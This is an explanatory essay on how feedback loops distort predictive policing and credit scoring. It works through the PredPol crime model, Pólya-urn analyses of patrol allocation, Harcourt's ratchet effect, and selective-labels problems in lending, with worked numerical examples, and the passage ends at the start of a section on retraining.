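# Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing and Credit Scoring

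## How patrol and lending systems make their own data

Predictive policing uses past crime records to decide where police should patrol. Credit scoring uses past borrowing records to estimate how likely someone is to repay a loan. In both, the organisation that acts on the forecast also collects much of the data for the next one. A feedback loop occurs when a system's decisions shape the data it learns from next.

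The policing loop repeats about once a day. Software uses recent crime records to predict which places will have the highest crime rates. Officers go to those places and record offences that would have gone unrecorded if they had been elsewhere. The next morning's forecast includes the new records. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, called the result "selection bias meets confirmation bias".

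The lending loop is slower. Someone who has never borrowed applies for a credit card. The lender requests the applicant's file from a credit bureau, finds no accounts in it, and refuses. Since no account opens, no payments, late or punctual, reach the file, and the next lender also finds no accounts. The application adds only a record of the lender's request, known as an inquiry. In *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, written for the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, Kambara and Luce (2025) do not count a file containing only inquiries as a credit record, because it shows no history of using credit.

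### How PredPol ranks map squares

PredPol, a commercial system later renamed Geolitica, adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks to crime. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, set out the method. It lays a grid over the city and gives each square *n* a predicted rate of crime at time *t*:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The sum runs over every recorded incident in that square before time *t*, and tᵢ is the time of incident *i*. The background rate μₙ is the square's usual rate of crime. The parameter θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω is how fast that effect fades. Suppose, for illustration, that θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. A burglary recorded this morning then adds 0.02 crimes a day to the square's predicted rate. After a week the addition has halved, and over all future days it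 adds up to 0.2 of a crime.

Mohler and colleagues estimate the background rate from the previous 365 days of incidents, using an iterative procedure that splits each incident between "background" and "aftershock of an earlier one". A single record can therefore raise a square's score both through a boost that fades and through a contribution to the background rate that lasts as long as the record stays in the one-year window. The formula has no term for income, population, street layout or patrols, although Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that police may interrupt a chain of aftershocks.

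The system then ranks the squares by score. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) studied a large US jurisdiction where the squares measured 500 by 500 feet and the 24 highest-scoring squares in each district became the patrol boxes for that shift. A square ranked 25th got no directed patrol, even if its score was only slightly below that of the square ranked 24th. The Los Angeles trials used 20 boxes of almost the same size. Officers visited them between calls, and PredPol's guidance suggested about six minutes an hour.

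The sum is made up of crime records, which arise in different ways. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) separate reported incidents, which residents or victims tell police about, from discovered incidents, which officers see themselves. Only discovered incidents depend directly on where the forecast sent the officer. Burglary victims can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, but hardly anyone reports their own drug possession. Arrests are a poor proxy (a measurable substitute) for offending, and *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) singles out discovered offences as the worst case.

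How strong the loop can be therefore depends on which types of crime the system uses. The Los Angeles trials used burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. PredPol said it left out drug crimes because officers can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. Leaving them out guards against feedback, but it does not make the records representative, because neighbourhoods also differ in how much crime their residents report, as Lum pointed out to critics in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes an explanation of why the same mathematics works for earthquakes, where neither problem arises: "you have seismographs everywhere".

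### How a credit file becomes a decision

Three companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep the nationwide credit files in the United States. Lenders supply most of the data: accounts opened, credit limits, balances, and whether payments arrived on time. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes how statisticians build a scoring model by analysing many such factors at once and weighting each by how well it helps to predict repayment. Strength in one factor can offset weakness in another. Models usually predict how likely a borrower is, relative to other borrowers, to fall 90 or more days behind on a debt within two years (Brevoort, Grimm and Kambara, *Data Point*, 2015).

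FICO, the company behind the most widely used US scores, publishes approximate weights in its *Introduction to Credit Scoring*. Payment history counts for 35 percent, amounts owed for 30, length of credit history for 15, and new credit and the mix of account types for 10 each. Scores generally run from 300 to 850. Lenders choose their own cut-offs, so one may keep its lowest interest rates for people above 730 and another for people above 760. The score leaves out the interest rate the borrower is already paying and the borrower's income, though lenders may look at income separately.

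Almost everything in that list depends on a lender having opened an account earlier. FICO gives no score unless the file contains an account at least six months old and an account with activity reported in the past six months. FICO says a shorter payment history does not support a consistently reliable score. The rule is sensible for any single forecast, but it also helps sustain the feedback loop, because lenders are much less likely to lend to someone without a score.

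A thin file is a credit record with too little history to support a reliable score, or any score. A person whose last account closed years ago can also lose their score, because the record goes stale once lenders stop reporting activity. Adults with no record at a nationwide bureau are called credit invisible. Kambara and Luce estimate that 2.7 percent of US adults were credit invisible in 2020.

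When ordinary lenders refuse a borrower with a thin credit file, the borrower builds up a history more slowly but can still do so. FICO suggests a secured card, for which the borrower puts down a deposit. If the issuer reports to the credit bureaus, small purchases paid off each month add to the borrower's history.

### Three ways a decision shapes the data

The term "feedback loop" covers several causal paths that are easy to confuse. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) lists five, grouped by which part of the system the decision affects. For patrols and loans, most of the argument depends on three mechanisms.

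A lender finds out whether an applicant would repay only by lending to them. Outcomes seen only for the cases a decision-maker chose are called selective labels. With only these labels, the lender builds its next model on accepted applicants, who differ from the population that applies, as Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fighting Sampling Bias*. The lender does at least know whom it refused, so it knows which outcomes are missing.

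Decisions also create new records. When an officer on patrol records an incident they discover, the count for that square rises by one, although the number of offences has not changed. Missing data are harder to spot in policing than in lending, because a square without patrols shows a zero, or a low count made up of residents' reports, instead of a blank. The PredPol formula uses that number as a measure of crime. In lending, approval creates an account, and the borrower's score rises with repayment or falls with default, while a refused applicant gets no repayment record.

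Decisions can also change the outcome. Patrols deter some crime, and high interest can cause default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that judges an applicant risky and charges more interest, which makes default more likely. A FICO score does not account for the interest rate, so it cannot be used to distinguish a default caused by the rate from one that would have happened anyway. Interest rates also affect who borrows. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) models a market in which safer applicants are more sensitive to borrowing costs, so high rates drive them away and leave a riskier pool.

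Deterrence and discovery can have opposite effects on the same patrol box, because deterrence reduces the records that raise its future score and discovery adds to them. Jabri found that PredPol patrols reduced serious property and violent crime, and found suggestive evidence that recorded traffic incidents went up. Whether the loop raises or lowers the box's score therefore depends on which crime types the forecast uses.

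A feedback loop can also mislead by pushing scores down. If patrols keep a dangerous square quiet, its score falls and the patrols leave, even though the risk without them has not changed. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a general pattern in which self-fulfilling predictions tend to produce overestimates of risk, while predictions that prompt successful prevention tend to produce underestimates.

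### Biased starts, lock-in and runaway loops

Some errors were in the records before anyone made a forecast. In Oakland's police data for 2010, Lum and Isaac found about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters of neighbourhoods as elsewhere although, by survey-based estimates, drug use was spread fairly evenly over the city. New data would gradually correct this bias if it were representative regardless of where the police patrolled.

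Lock-in occurs when a wrong estimate persists, without necessarily growing, because decisions based on it prevent the collection of data that would correct it. For example, a lender that overestimates the risk of self-employed applicants and rejects them all never sees any of them repay.

In a runaway loop, decisions move further and further from what the true rates would justify. In the standard example, a model by Ensign and colleagues, an area where police find a crime on 11 percent of visits ends up with all the patrols, and an area where they find one on 10 percent ends up with none. Starting with representative historical data would not prevent this. Lum argued in HRDAG's answers to critics that applying the algorithm makes even representative data unrepresentative.

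Feedback can also correct an initial error. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system that began by underestimating one group's interest in an item, and the error shrank towards zero as accurate information about those users came in. The lending equivalent is an applicant who scores too low, gets the loan anyway, and repays it. A feedback loop alone therefore does not show that a system is going wrong. It also matters whether the system's decisions still allow it to receive evidence that contradicts its predictions.

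### Why accuracy on later data cannot settle the matter

The usual way to test a forecast is to compare it with what happened next. Suppose two squares each have ten drug offences a week. Police patrol one and record five offences. Nobody patrols the other or reports anything there, so the record shows none. A forecast that placed all the crime in the first square would match the record perfectly, even though half the offences happened in the second.

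In lending, the test counts loans that go bad as the model's mistakes, but it misses refused applicants who would have repaid. Kozodoi and colleagues note that testing on accepted applicants overestimates a scorecard's performance, because the earlier scoring rated these people least risky.

More generally, Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it fits the data that result from its own use at least as well as any other model would. Retraining a stable model on those data returns the same model.

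Their worked example is a biased coin, but it also applies to loans. Suppose two groups of borrowers would default at rates of 70 and 30 percent if the bank forecast 50 percent for everyone, and each ten points that a forecast is above or below 50 moves the true rate two points in the same direction. The stable forecasts are then 75 and 25 percent. When the bank acts on them, the groups default at exactly those rates, so an audit of forecasts against outcomes would find no error. Yet the forecasts caused ten points of the 50-point gap between the groups.

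Minimising prediction error does not fix this. In the same example, the forecasts with the lowest squared error are even more extreme, at about 83 and 17 percent, because pushing the groups further apart makes their outcomes easier to predict. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) also constructs a case in which the prediction error of stable models can be arbitrarily far above the lowest achievable.

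Measured accuracy can also fall because patrols suppress crime in the places the algorithm flags. In one Los Angeles division, Mohler and colleagues found that the algorithm's boxes captured 4.7 percent of crimes on days when officers did not receive them and 3.9 percent on days when officers did. They expected a drop for this reason, but the counts (46 crimes against 38) are small enough for chance to explain the difference. They call withholding the forecasts a silent test. It keeps that day's directed patrols from affecting the score, but it still measures the forecast against recorded crime.

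A better test needs outcomes from cases that the forecast did not select. Kozodoi and colleagues had such data because a micro-lending business had approved a sample of applicants at random.

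## The urn model of patrol allocation

The idea that police records can reinforce their own bias is older than patrol software. The law professor Bernard Harcourt described it in *The Ratchet Effect*, a chapter of *Against Prediction* (2007), his book on profiling, sentencing and parole. In the ratchet effect, police search one group more often because that group appears more often in the arrest figures. With each round of searches, the group's share of the people whom police catch and courts punish rises further above its share of the people who offend.

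Diggit Magazine's *The irrationality of ethnic profiling* retells Harcourt's example of a city of a million people. A minority of 200,000 offends at a rate of 8 percent and the majority at 6 percent, so the minority accounts for 25 percent of offenders. Police can make 10,000 searches. If they search at random, 2,000 searches fall on the minority and find 160 offenders, while the other 8,000 find 480. The minority then makes up 25 percent of the offenders found, which matches its actual share. If police search 4,000 members of the minority instead, they find 320 offenders there and 360 in the majority. The total rises by only 40, but the number of minority offenders found doubles and now makes up 47 percent of the total.

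The ratchet effect begins when police treat that 47 percent as information about who offends. If they divide each round's searches in proportion to the previous round's catch, the ratio of minority to majority searches grows by a factor of 8/6 every round. The minority's share of searches rises from 40 percent to 47, 54, 61, 68 and 74, though the minority still accounts for only a quarter of offenders. Starting with random searches only delays the increase. If both groups offended at the same rate, the factor would be one, and the minority's share of both searches and offenders caught would stay at 40 percent.

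Critics replied that no sensible police force would behave like this. *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (2008) objects that the argument assumes searches deter nobody. It also argues that police who accepted the logic of profiling would search only the higher-offending group from the start, instead of shifting towards it gradually. Barnes (2008), in *Against Judgment*, adds that police could stop the ratchet by allowing for the bias in their sample or, better, by collecting an unbiased one. According to Barnes, Harcourt later acknowledged that the effect is inconsistent with rational behaviour.

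The objection about deterrence is the weaker one. Harcourt's blog post *Henry Louis Gates Jr Racial Profiling* (2009) says the ratchet occurs even if offenders do not respond to policing at all, and makes a separate argument for the case where they do. The objection about a logical mistake is harder to answer, at least for human police, because an officer might notice that a group is overrepresented in arrests because officers keep searching it. But a formula that uses crime counts and has no term for patrols, such as PredPol's, repeats the mistake every day even if nobody believes it.

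### One officer and two districts

Ensign and colleagues modelled a precinct that allocates patrols using recorded incidents, even though where it patrols affects what gets recorded. The precinct has one officer and two districts. An urn holds one ball for each recorded incident, red for district 1 and black for district 2. Each morning a dispatcher draws a ball at random and sends the officer to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime, the dispatcher puts the ball back with another of the same colour. If not, the dispatcher puts back only the drawn ball.

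The share of red balls, *x*, is therefore both the system's estimate of district 1's share of crime and the probability that the officer goes to district 1 tomorrow. A visit that finds nothing adds no ball, so the urn does not record how many visits it took to produce the balls.

The other assumptions are generous to the police. An officer who visits a district finds crime at the true rate, so prejudice and poor record-keeping cannot explain anything that goes wrong. In the model, patrols do not deter crime and, for now, residents do not report it.

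### Equal crime rates

Suppose first that the officer finds a crime with the same probability in either district. Days without a discovery change nothing, so only the order of the discoveries matters. Start with one red and one black ball. The chance that the first *k* new balls are red and the next *n* − *k* are black is

k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

Any other order of *k* red and *n* − *k* black balls has the same probability, and there are n! / (k! (n − k)!) such orders. Multiplying the number of orders by the probability of each gives 1/(n + 1), whatever the value of *k*. After 99 discoveries, the records are as likely to show none in district 1 as 50 or all 99, even though crime is split evenly between the districts.

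If the urn starts with more balls, n₁ red and n₂ black, the share of red balls converges to a random limit drawn from the beta distribution with parameters n₁ and n₂, whose density at *x* is proportional to x^(n₁ − 1) (1 − x)^(n₂ − 1). Ensign and colleagues take this result from Renlund's *Generalized Polya urns via stochastic approximation* (2010), which treats it as well known.

The average of this distribution is the starting share, n₁/(n₁ + n₂), and the spread around it shrinks as the counts grow. The outcome is therefore mostly luck when the starting records are few, but long records largely determine it. The two Oakland districts with the most incidents in the data Ensign and colleagues used had 609 and 379. If their true crime rates were equal, about 19 urns in 20 would settle within three percentage points of 61.6 percent, the share in the old records. The correct share would then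 be 50 percent, but nothing in the process pulls the urn towards it, and this is lock-in. If the dispatcher instead tossed a fair coin each morning to choose the district, the same officer's records would converge to an even split.

### Unequal crime rates

Now let the officer find a crime with probability λ₁ in district 1 and λ₂ in district 2. On an average day the urn gains λ₁x red balls and λ₂(1 − x) black ones. The red share rises if red balls make up more than *x* of the new balls, so the direction of movement depends on the sign of

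f(x) = (new red balls) − x × (all new balls) = (λ₁ − λ₂) x (1 − x)

If λ₁ is larger, this is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, so the red share keeps rising towards 1. If λ₂ is larger, the red share falls towards 0. The starting records now affect only how long the share takes to approach its limit. A district with a rate of 11 percent therefore eventually receives all the patrols when the other district's rate is 10 percent.

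No split that sends patrols to both districts can last. Suppose patrols had settled at *r* visits to district 2 for each visit to district 1. District 2 would then produce 1.1*r* discoveries for each discovery in district 1, because it yields 1.1 times as many per visit. But the system sets the ratio of patrols equal to the ratio of records, so *r* would have to equal 1.1*r*, which no positive *r* satisfies. The problem arises because the system counts discoveries from extra visits as extra crime. Dividing each district's discoveries by its visits would remove the problem, since the result would be 10 and 11 per hundred however the officer's time was split. The patrol shares would then be 47.6 and 52.4 percent.

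In the published proof, Ensign and colleagues replace the random additions with fixed ones, adding λ₁ of a ball after every visit to district 1. The resulting urn matches the original only on average, though they call the two identical. The conclusion still holds, because statisticians had already proved it for random additions in a very different setting.

May and Flournoy (2009), in *Asymptotics in response-adaptive designs generated by a two-color, randomly reinforced urn*, study an urn model for clinical trials. Each colour of ball stands for one of two treatments, and a patient's good response to a treatment adds balls of its colour. The share of patients assigned to the better treatment grows towards 100%, which is what the trial's designers want.

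May and Flournoy also work out how fast the runaway happens. After *n* draws, the number of visits to the weaker option grows in proportion to *n* raised to the ratio of the two rates. For rates of 10 and 11 percent, that is n^(10/11), so the quieter district's share of visits shrinks like n^(−1/11). Once the share is small, halving it again takes 2¹¹, or 2,048, times as many visits. With rates of 5 and 10 percent, it would take only four times as many. The runaway is thus slowest when the rates are close, which is also when sending nearly every patrol to one district seems most absurd. A precinct with one officer and a one-point gap would not get close to the limit in any realistic amount of time.

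In the trial version, statisticians count every patient, including those who do not respond, so they can divide responses by patients to estimate each treatment's response rate. May and Flournoy show that both estimates converge to the true rates even as the share of patients given the better treatment approaches 100 percent, because the number given the weaker treatment still grows without limit. The precinct errs by treating the share of balls as the share of crime. If it logged its visits, it could recover the 10 and 11 percent rates from the same urn.

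### What the patrols are for

Whether the lopsided allocation is itself a fault depends on the goal. Ensign and colleagues want each district's share of the police to match its share of the crime. They justify this goal in a footnote with a special case that applies to few police departments: if there were exactly enough officers to stop all crime, a proportional deployment would police every district perfectly.

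A department that wanted the most discoveries would instead send every patrol to the 11 percent district, which yields 11 discoveries per hundred visits, against about 10.5 under the proportional split. By that standard, the runaway urn reaches the right allocation, though inefficiently. *Response-adaptive randomization* (2014), an overview of trial designs, advises against this urn where statistical power matters, because its allocations vary so much between runs.

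Reducing crime is a third possible aim, and it can conflict with the other two. Shalizi's *Harcourt contra divinationem* explains the conflict using Harcourt's model of profiling. If the number of searches is fixed, searching the minority more means searching the majority less, and members of the majority may then offend more. In Harcourt's city, profiling caught 40 more offenders. If it also raised the majority's offending rate from 6 to 6.5 percent while the minority's did not change, there would be 4,000 more offenders. The result depends on how strongly each group responds to policing, which Shalizi notes nobody had measured for the controversial cases. Barnes suspects that police may favour success rates because they are easy to count, while the effect of policing on crime is not.

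The urn's estimate of crime is wrong under any of these goals. In the limit, it shows no crime in a district where an officer would find some on one visit in ten. The estimate would mislead anyone who used it for another purpose, such as deciding where to put street lighting or victim services.

### What happens if patrols deter crime

In the urn model, λ₁ and λ₂ stay fixed no matter where the officer goes. The economists John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd had earlier modelled vehicle searches in which people do change their behaviour in response to policing, in an article Barnes describes. In their model, police search whichever group yields more contraband, that group responds by carrying less, and the process stops when searches of both groups are equally productive.

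By lowering crime, patrols can also keep the urn from sending every patrol to one district. Suppose the crime rates without patrols are 10 percent in district 1 and 11 percent in district 2, and that patrols lower a district's rate in proportion to its share of them, by up to two points if it gets them all. When district 2 gets 75 percent of patrols, its rate falls by 1.5 points and district 1's by 0.5. Both rates are then 9.5 percent, so f(x) is zero. If district 2's share rises further, its rate drops below district 1's and the urn shifts patrols back toward district 1.

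Deterrence therefore prevents the extreme result if it is strong enough. In this example, full patrols must lower a district's rate by more than the original gap of one point, or the rates never meet and district 2 still ends up with all the patrols. Even when the rates do meet, district 2 gets 75 percent of patrols, far above the 52.4 percent that the proportional goal would give. A model without deterrence exaggerates how concentrated patrols can become, but adding deterrence does not make the records a fair measure of crime.

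### Adding residents' reports

Most police databases also contain incidents that residents reported, and these arrive whether or not the officer is there. Let d₁ and d₂ be the rates at which a visiting officer discovers incidents, and r₁ and r₂ the rates at which residents report them. Discovered incidents carry weight *w* in the records and reported ones carry weight *v*, with w + v = 1. The replacement matrix then gives the average number of balls that each kind of day adds:

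| Where the officer goes | Red balls added (district 1) | Black balls added (district 2) |
|---|---|---|
| District 1 | w d₁ + v r₁ | v r₂ |
| District 2 | v r₁ | w d₂ + v r₂ |

Without reports, the off-diagonal entries were zero, and a district without a visit could gain nothing. Now both districts gain balls every day. The same reasoning as before gives the direction in which the red share moves:

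f(x) = Δx² − (Δ + R)x + v r₁

Here Δ = w(d₂ − d₁) is the weighted gap in discoveries and R = v(r₁ + r₂) is the weighted total of reports. The share settles where f(x) is zero and slopes downwards, so that a small push in either direction dies away. Ensign and colleagues give the solution as

x = ν − √(ν² − v r₁/Δ), where ν = ½ + R/(2Δ)

This root is correct only if district 2 has more crime. Stability requires 2Δx < Δ + R, and dividing by Δ reverses the inequality when Δ is negative, so the square root needs a plus sign if district 1 has more crime. When the two crime rates are equal, Δ is zero, the quadratic term disappears, and the share settles at r₁/(r₁ + r₂).

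The difference in sign matters as soon as one puts in the Oakland numbers. From survey-based estimates of drug use, Ensign and colleagues take daily rates of 3.69 incidents in the busiest district and 2.82 in the second busiest. These are average counts, so they can exceed one. The busiest district should get 3.69/6.51, or 56.7 percent, of the patrols. Suppose officers and residents both record crime at the true rates and both sources have a weight of one half. With the busiest district as district 1, Δ is −0.435, R is 3.255 and v r₁ is 1.845, so the equation is

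−0.435x² − 2.82x + 1.845 = 0

The stable root is 0.599. The printed formula would return about −7.1, which cannot be a share of anything.

A check by hand confirms the 59.9 percent. At that split, the busiest district gains 1.845 balls a day from reports and, on average, 1.105 from discoveries. The other district gains 1.41 from reports and an average of 0.565 from discoveries. The busiest district therefore gains 2.95 of the 4.925 balls added each day, which is again 59.9 percent.

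In this case, the reports limit a runaway loop to an overshoot of about three percentage points. In the 10-against-11 example, the second district gets 53.6 percent of patrols instead of all of them, and the correct share is 52.4 percent. With equal weights and accurate recording, the overshoot never exceeds about seven points for any pair of crime rates. Ensign and colleagues conclude more pessimistically that feedback stays harmless only if police almost entirely ignore discovered incidents or the districts have similar crime rates. They rely partly on a simplified formula that multiplies the correct share by R/(R + Δ). For Oakland, that formula gives 65.4 percent, an overshoot nearly three times the actual one, because it drops a term as large as the one it keeps.

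Solving the same equation for other weights shows how much the result depends on reports:

| Weight on reported incidents | Busiest district's share of patrols (correct share 56.7%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 96.9% |
| 10% | 77.6% |
| 25% | 65.7% |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 100% | 56.7% |

With equal weights, reports supply about two-thirds of the balls, because they come in from both districts every day, while discoveries come only from the district where the officer is. That share may be realistic for burglary, but a system that learned from drug incidents, which the Oakland rates describe, would belong near the top of the table.

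Reports also reduce the influence of historical records. As long as reports carry some weight, the equation has a single stable solution, which does not depend on the starting number of balls. A precinct with badly skewed records would move towards the same split as one with good records.

### If reports do not track crime

All of this assumes that residents report crime at its true rate, which Ensign and colleagues call one of their most crucial assumptions. Without it, they expect the runaway problem to remain and say that their remedy, a filter on discovered incidents, might stop working.

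The equation gives a rough estimate of how uneven reporting affects the allocation. Suppose residents of Oakland's busiest district report only half as much of their crime as residents of the other district, while officers still discover it at the true rate. With equal weights, the busiest district's share of patrols falls from 59.9 to 44.1 percent, when it should still be 56.7 percent. Uneven reporting therefore causes a larger error than feedback did, and in the opposite direction. If the system used reports alone, the share would be even lower, at 39.5 percent. Discovered incidents improve the allocation here because they reflect crime that residents did not report.

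Dropping discovered incidents is therefore a safe fix only where reporting is fairly even. Patrols could also change how much residents report, for example by making officers easier to approach or by making residents avoid them. Ensign and colleagues suspect that their results with reports look too good because the model omits this effect.

### The urn simulations

To see how the urn behaves over a few years instead of in the limit, Ensign and colleagues simulated it with data from Lum and Isaac's study of Oakland. They compared the busiest district with the second busiest, and then with a randomly chosen one whose estimated rate was 2.36 incidents a day. Each district started with one ball per past incident, which gave the busiest 609, the second busiest 379 and the randomly chosen one 7. They ran each comparison 1,000 times, for 1,000 days each time. To imitate PredPol's limited memory,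 they gave every ball a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day.

With discovered incidents only, the urn converged to sending the whole force to the busiest district in both comparisons. That district's correct share was 56.7 percent when paired with the second busiest district and 61.0 percent when paired with the random one. Adding reported incidents at equal weight reduced the error, but the urn still converged to the wrong share.

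The comparison with the second busiest district is better evidence of a runaway, because the urn starts at 62 percent and has room to rise. Against the random district, it starts with 609 balls to 7, or almost 99 percent, so most of the distortion is already in the old records. Estimated drug use in those two districts differed by a factor of about 1.6, while recorded incidents differed by a factor of 87. Once reports are added, the equation gives a limit of 65.9 percent for this comparison, so reports undo most of the initial bias but leave an overshoot of about five points.

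When only discovered incidents are added to the urn, forgetting old records speeds up the runaway. At three or four discoveries a day and a daily loss of 1 percent, the urn shrinks from 988 balls to about 350, and each new discovery then shifts the shares more. Ensign and colleagues report similar results without the decay. The runaway is slower in that case, and if the urn follows its average path, the busiest district's share rises from 62 to only about 70 percent in 1,000 days.

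Decay can also turn a locked-in split of patrols into the complete abandonment of one district. In the original urn, no ball ever disappears, so each district always has some chance of a visit. With decay, a district can lose its last ball, after which it gets no visits and, without reports, no new balls. This can happen by chance even when two districts have identical crime rates. Ensign and colleagues say they know of no mathematical description of the long-run behaviour with decay, so they rely on the simulations.

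### More districts, and ranking in place of chance

Real cities have many more than two districts. Ensign and colleagues expect the feedback problem to be the same with more districts, and for discovered incidents the mathematics supports them. In *Multi-color Randomly Reinforced Urn for Adaptive Designs*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2008) find that the allocation also converges to the best option in an urn with any number of colours. Convergence is likely to be very slow, however, because the few busiest of hundreds of map squares are likely to have very similar rates, and May and Flournoy showed that similar rates take extremely long to separate.

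The way the urn model chooses a district is a bigger departure from practice. It sends the officer to each district with probability equal to that district's share of the records, so even a district with 10 percent of the records gets a visit about every ten days. PredPol instead ranks the squares and sends patrols to those at the top of the list.

With one officer and two districts, ranking always sends the officer to the district with more balls. If only discovered incidents count, a district that starts with 609 balls gets every visit from the first day, and the one with 379 never gains another ball, even if it has more crime. The urn, by contrast, ends up favouring the district with the higher crime rate.

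Reports help less under this rule too. With equal weights and accurate recording, the district that the officer visits gains balls at its full crime rate, from both discoveries and reports. The other district gains them only from reports, at half its crime rate. A district that starts behind can therefore overtake the leader only if it has more than twice as much crime. If it has 1.9 times as much, it gets no patrols, although it should get about two-thirds of them.

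## Models of lending when refused loans leave no outcome

A lender has no repayment record for an applicant it refuses. Let *x* be everything the lender records about an applicant, D the decision (1 for a loan, 0 for a refusal) and Y the outcome (1 if the applicant would repay, 0 if not). The lender sees Y only when D = 1, which is known as the selective-labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a court that keeps a defendant in jail cannot find out whether that defendant would have returned for trial.

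The lender wants to know how often applicants with features *x* would repay if they all got loans. That rate is a weighted average:

P(Y = 1 | x) = π(x) p₁(x) + (1 − π(x)) p₀(x)

Here π(x) is the share of such applicants who get loans, p₁(x) is their repayment rate, and p₀(x) is the rate at which the refused applicants would have repaid. The lender's records give π and p₁ but not p₀. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) stresses that more records of the same kind do not help determine p₀.

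If the lender decides using only *x* and chance, p₀ equals p₁, so the lender can use p₁ for refused applicants. Two common practices prevent this. One is letting staff overrule the scorecard. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of staff who refuse someone because of a court judgment over a debt, which the scorecard does not include. The refused applicants are then riskier than accepted ones with the same *x*. The other is a fixed cut-off. π(x) is zero below it, so the lender has no accepted applicants there from whom to estimate p₁ and has to extrapolate from people above the cut-off.

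According to Mansouri's data, the online lending platform LendingClub refused 337,277 applications in 2012 and issued 53,367 loans whose outcomes are known. Of those loans, 8,644, or 16 percent, defaulted. The repayment records are consistent with a default rate across all these applications of anywhere from 2 percent, if every refused applicant would have repaid, to 89 percent, if none would have.

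Mansouri narrows such ranges by assuming a limit on how far the odds of default can differ between funded and refused applicants with the same features. If the odds among all refused applicants were between half and double those among funded ones, the overall default rate would lie between 10 and 26 percent. But researchers cannot confirm any such limit from LendingClub's records. None of the 180,903 applications with a recorded score below 660, the platform's minimum, led to a loan.

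The missing outcomes can also change which model looks best. Mansouri compared three models by their average error on the worst 5 percent of predictions. One, a logistic regression that gave defaults double weight, did best on issued loans but worst on the estimates for all applicants. Those estimates extrapolate below 660, so they are weak evidence about which model is best.

Refused applicants may well be worse risks. In Kozodoi and colleagues' micro-lending data, 39 percent of accepted borrowers fell at least three months behind, against 66 percent in a sample of applicants whom the lender approved at random. But the lender's selection cannot explain the whole difference. The lender had accepted 39,579 applicants and refused 18,047, so even if every refused applicant had fallen behind, the combined rate would be only 58 percent. The random sample must differ in some other way, perhaps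 because its members applied at a different time.

### Ten loans to an unfamiliar group

Suppose a lender earns 20 on a loan if the borrower repays and loses 80 if the borrower defaults. At a repayment rate of *p*, the average profit is 20p − 80(1 − p), or 100p − 80, so the lender breaks even at 80 percent. A group of applicants new to this lender would repay 85 percent of the time, for an average profit of 5 per loan. The lender does not know this rate, so it makes ten trial loans and will keep lending to the group if at least eight borrowers repay.

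The chance that seven or fewer repay is

1 − (0.85¹⁰ + 10 × 0.85⁹ × 0.15 + 45 × 0.85⁸ × 0.15²) = 1 − (0.197 + 0.347 + 0.276) = 0.18

In 18 percent of cases, the lender concludes that the group repays at most 70 percent of the time and stops lending to it. Without new loans, the lender sees no new outcomes, so its estimate never changes. It forgoes an average profit of 5 on every later applicant from the group, and creditworthy people go without loans.

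The chance that the lender eventually abandons the group rises to about 55 percent if it recalculates the repayment rate after every further loan and stops as soon as the rate falls below 80 percent. A lender that saw eight of the first ten borrowers repay is exactly at break-even, so it stops if the next borrower defaults. Making 100 loans before the first check lowers the chance of stopping at that check to about 7 percent.

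Now suppose the lender thinks a group is safe, but its members repay only 70 percent of the time. Ten loans are often too few to reveal the mistake, because there is a 38 percent chance that at least eight borrowers repay. But the lender then keeps lending and sees more outcomes. The chance that at least 80 of 100 borrowers repay is only about 2 percent, and a lender that keeps checking is certain to stop lending to the group eventually.

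*Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) calls wrongful rejections "self-fulfilling" and wrongful acceptances "self-correcting". A lender can learn from a loan that defaults but not from one it never made, so its remaining mistakes come to be mostly refusals. This is the argument for exploration, which means making some loans the model does not favour to learn from their outcomes.

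Pacchiano and colleagues assume that outcomes arrive immediately, but a real lender may wait months for a default and make many more bad loans before it corrects its model. Each one costs the lender money and damages a borrower's credit record.

### Why the lender gets stuck and the urn runs away

The lender's error stays the same size. If the lender estimated 70 percent on the day it stopped lending, it will still estimate 70 percent ten years later. In the urn model of Ensign and colleagues, by contrast, a district with slightly more crime gradually receives all the patrols.

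The difference comes from division. The lender divides repayments by loans, so extra loans to a group do not by themselves raise its estimated repayment rate. The urn never divides discoveries by visits. How the organisation turns its estimates into decisions matters too:

| What the record measures | Decisions in proportion to the record | Decisions by cut-off or ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Number of discoveries or repayments | Runaway: the 11 percent district eventually gets every patrol | Lock-in from the start: the district with more old records gets every patrol |
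| Discoveries per visit, or repayments per loan | Estimates approach the true rates | Lock-in when bad luck puts a good group below the cut-off |

PredPol's formula is closest to the top right cell, although residents' reports weaken the effect. A lender that estimates default rates and applies a cut-off belongs in the bottom right cell.

Either field could use the other's allocation method. If a lender divided its loans in proportion to how many each group had repaid, a group that repaid 90 percent of the time would eventually get all the loans and one that repaid 85 percent would get none, even though both were profitable. If police logged their visits but patrolled only places with a high discovery rate, they could abandon a place after a few fruitless visits and never find out whether they were wrong, just as a lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

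### Retraining on accepted applicants

Most lenders fit one model to all their past borrowers, rather than keeping a separate tally for each group, and retrain it as new outcomes arrive. The model can then learn something about refused applicants from accepted ones who resemble them.

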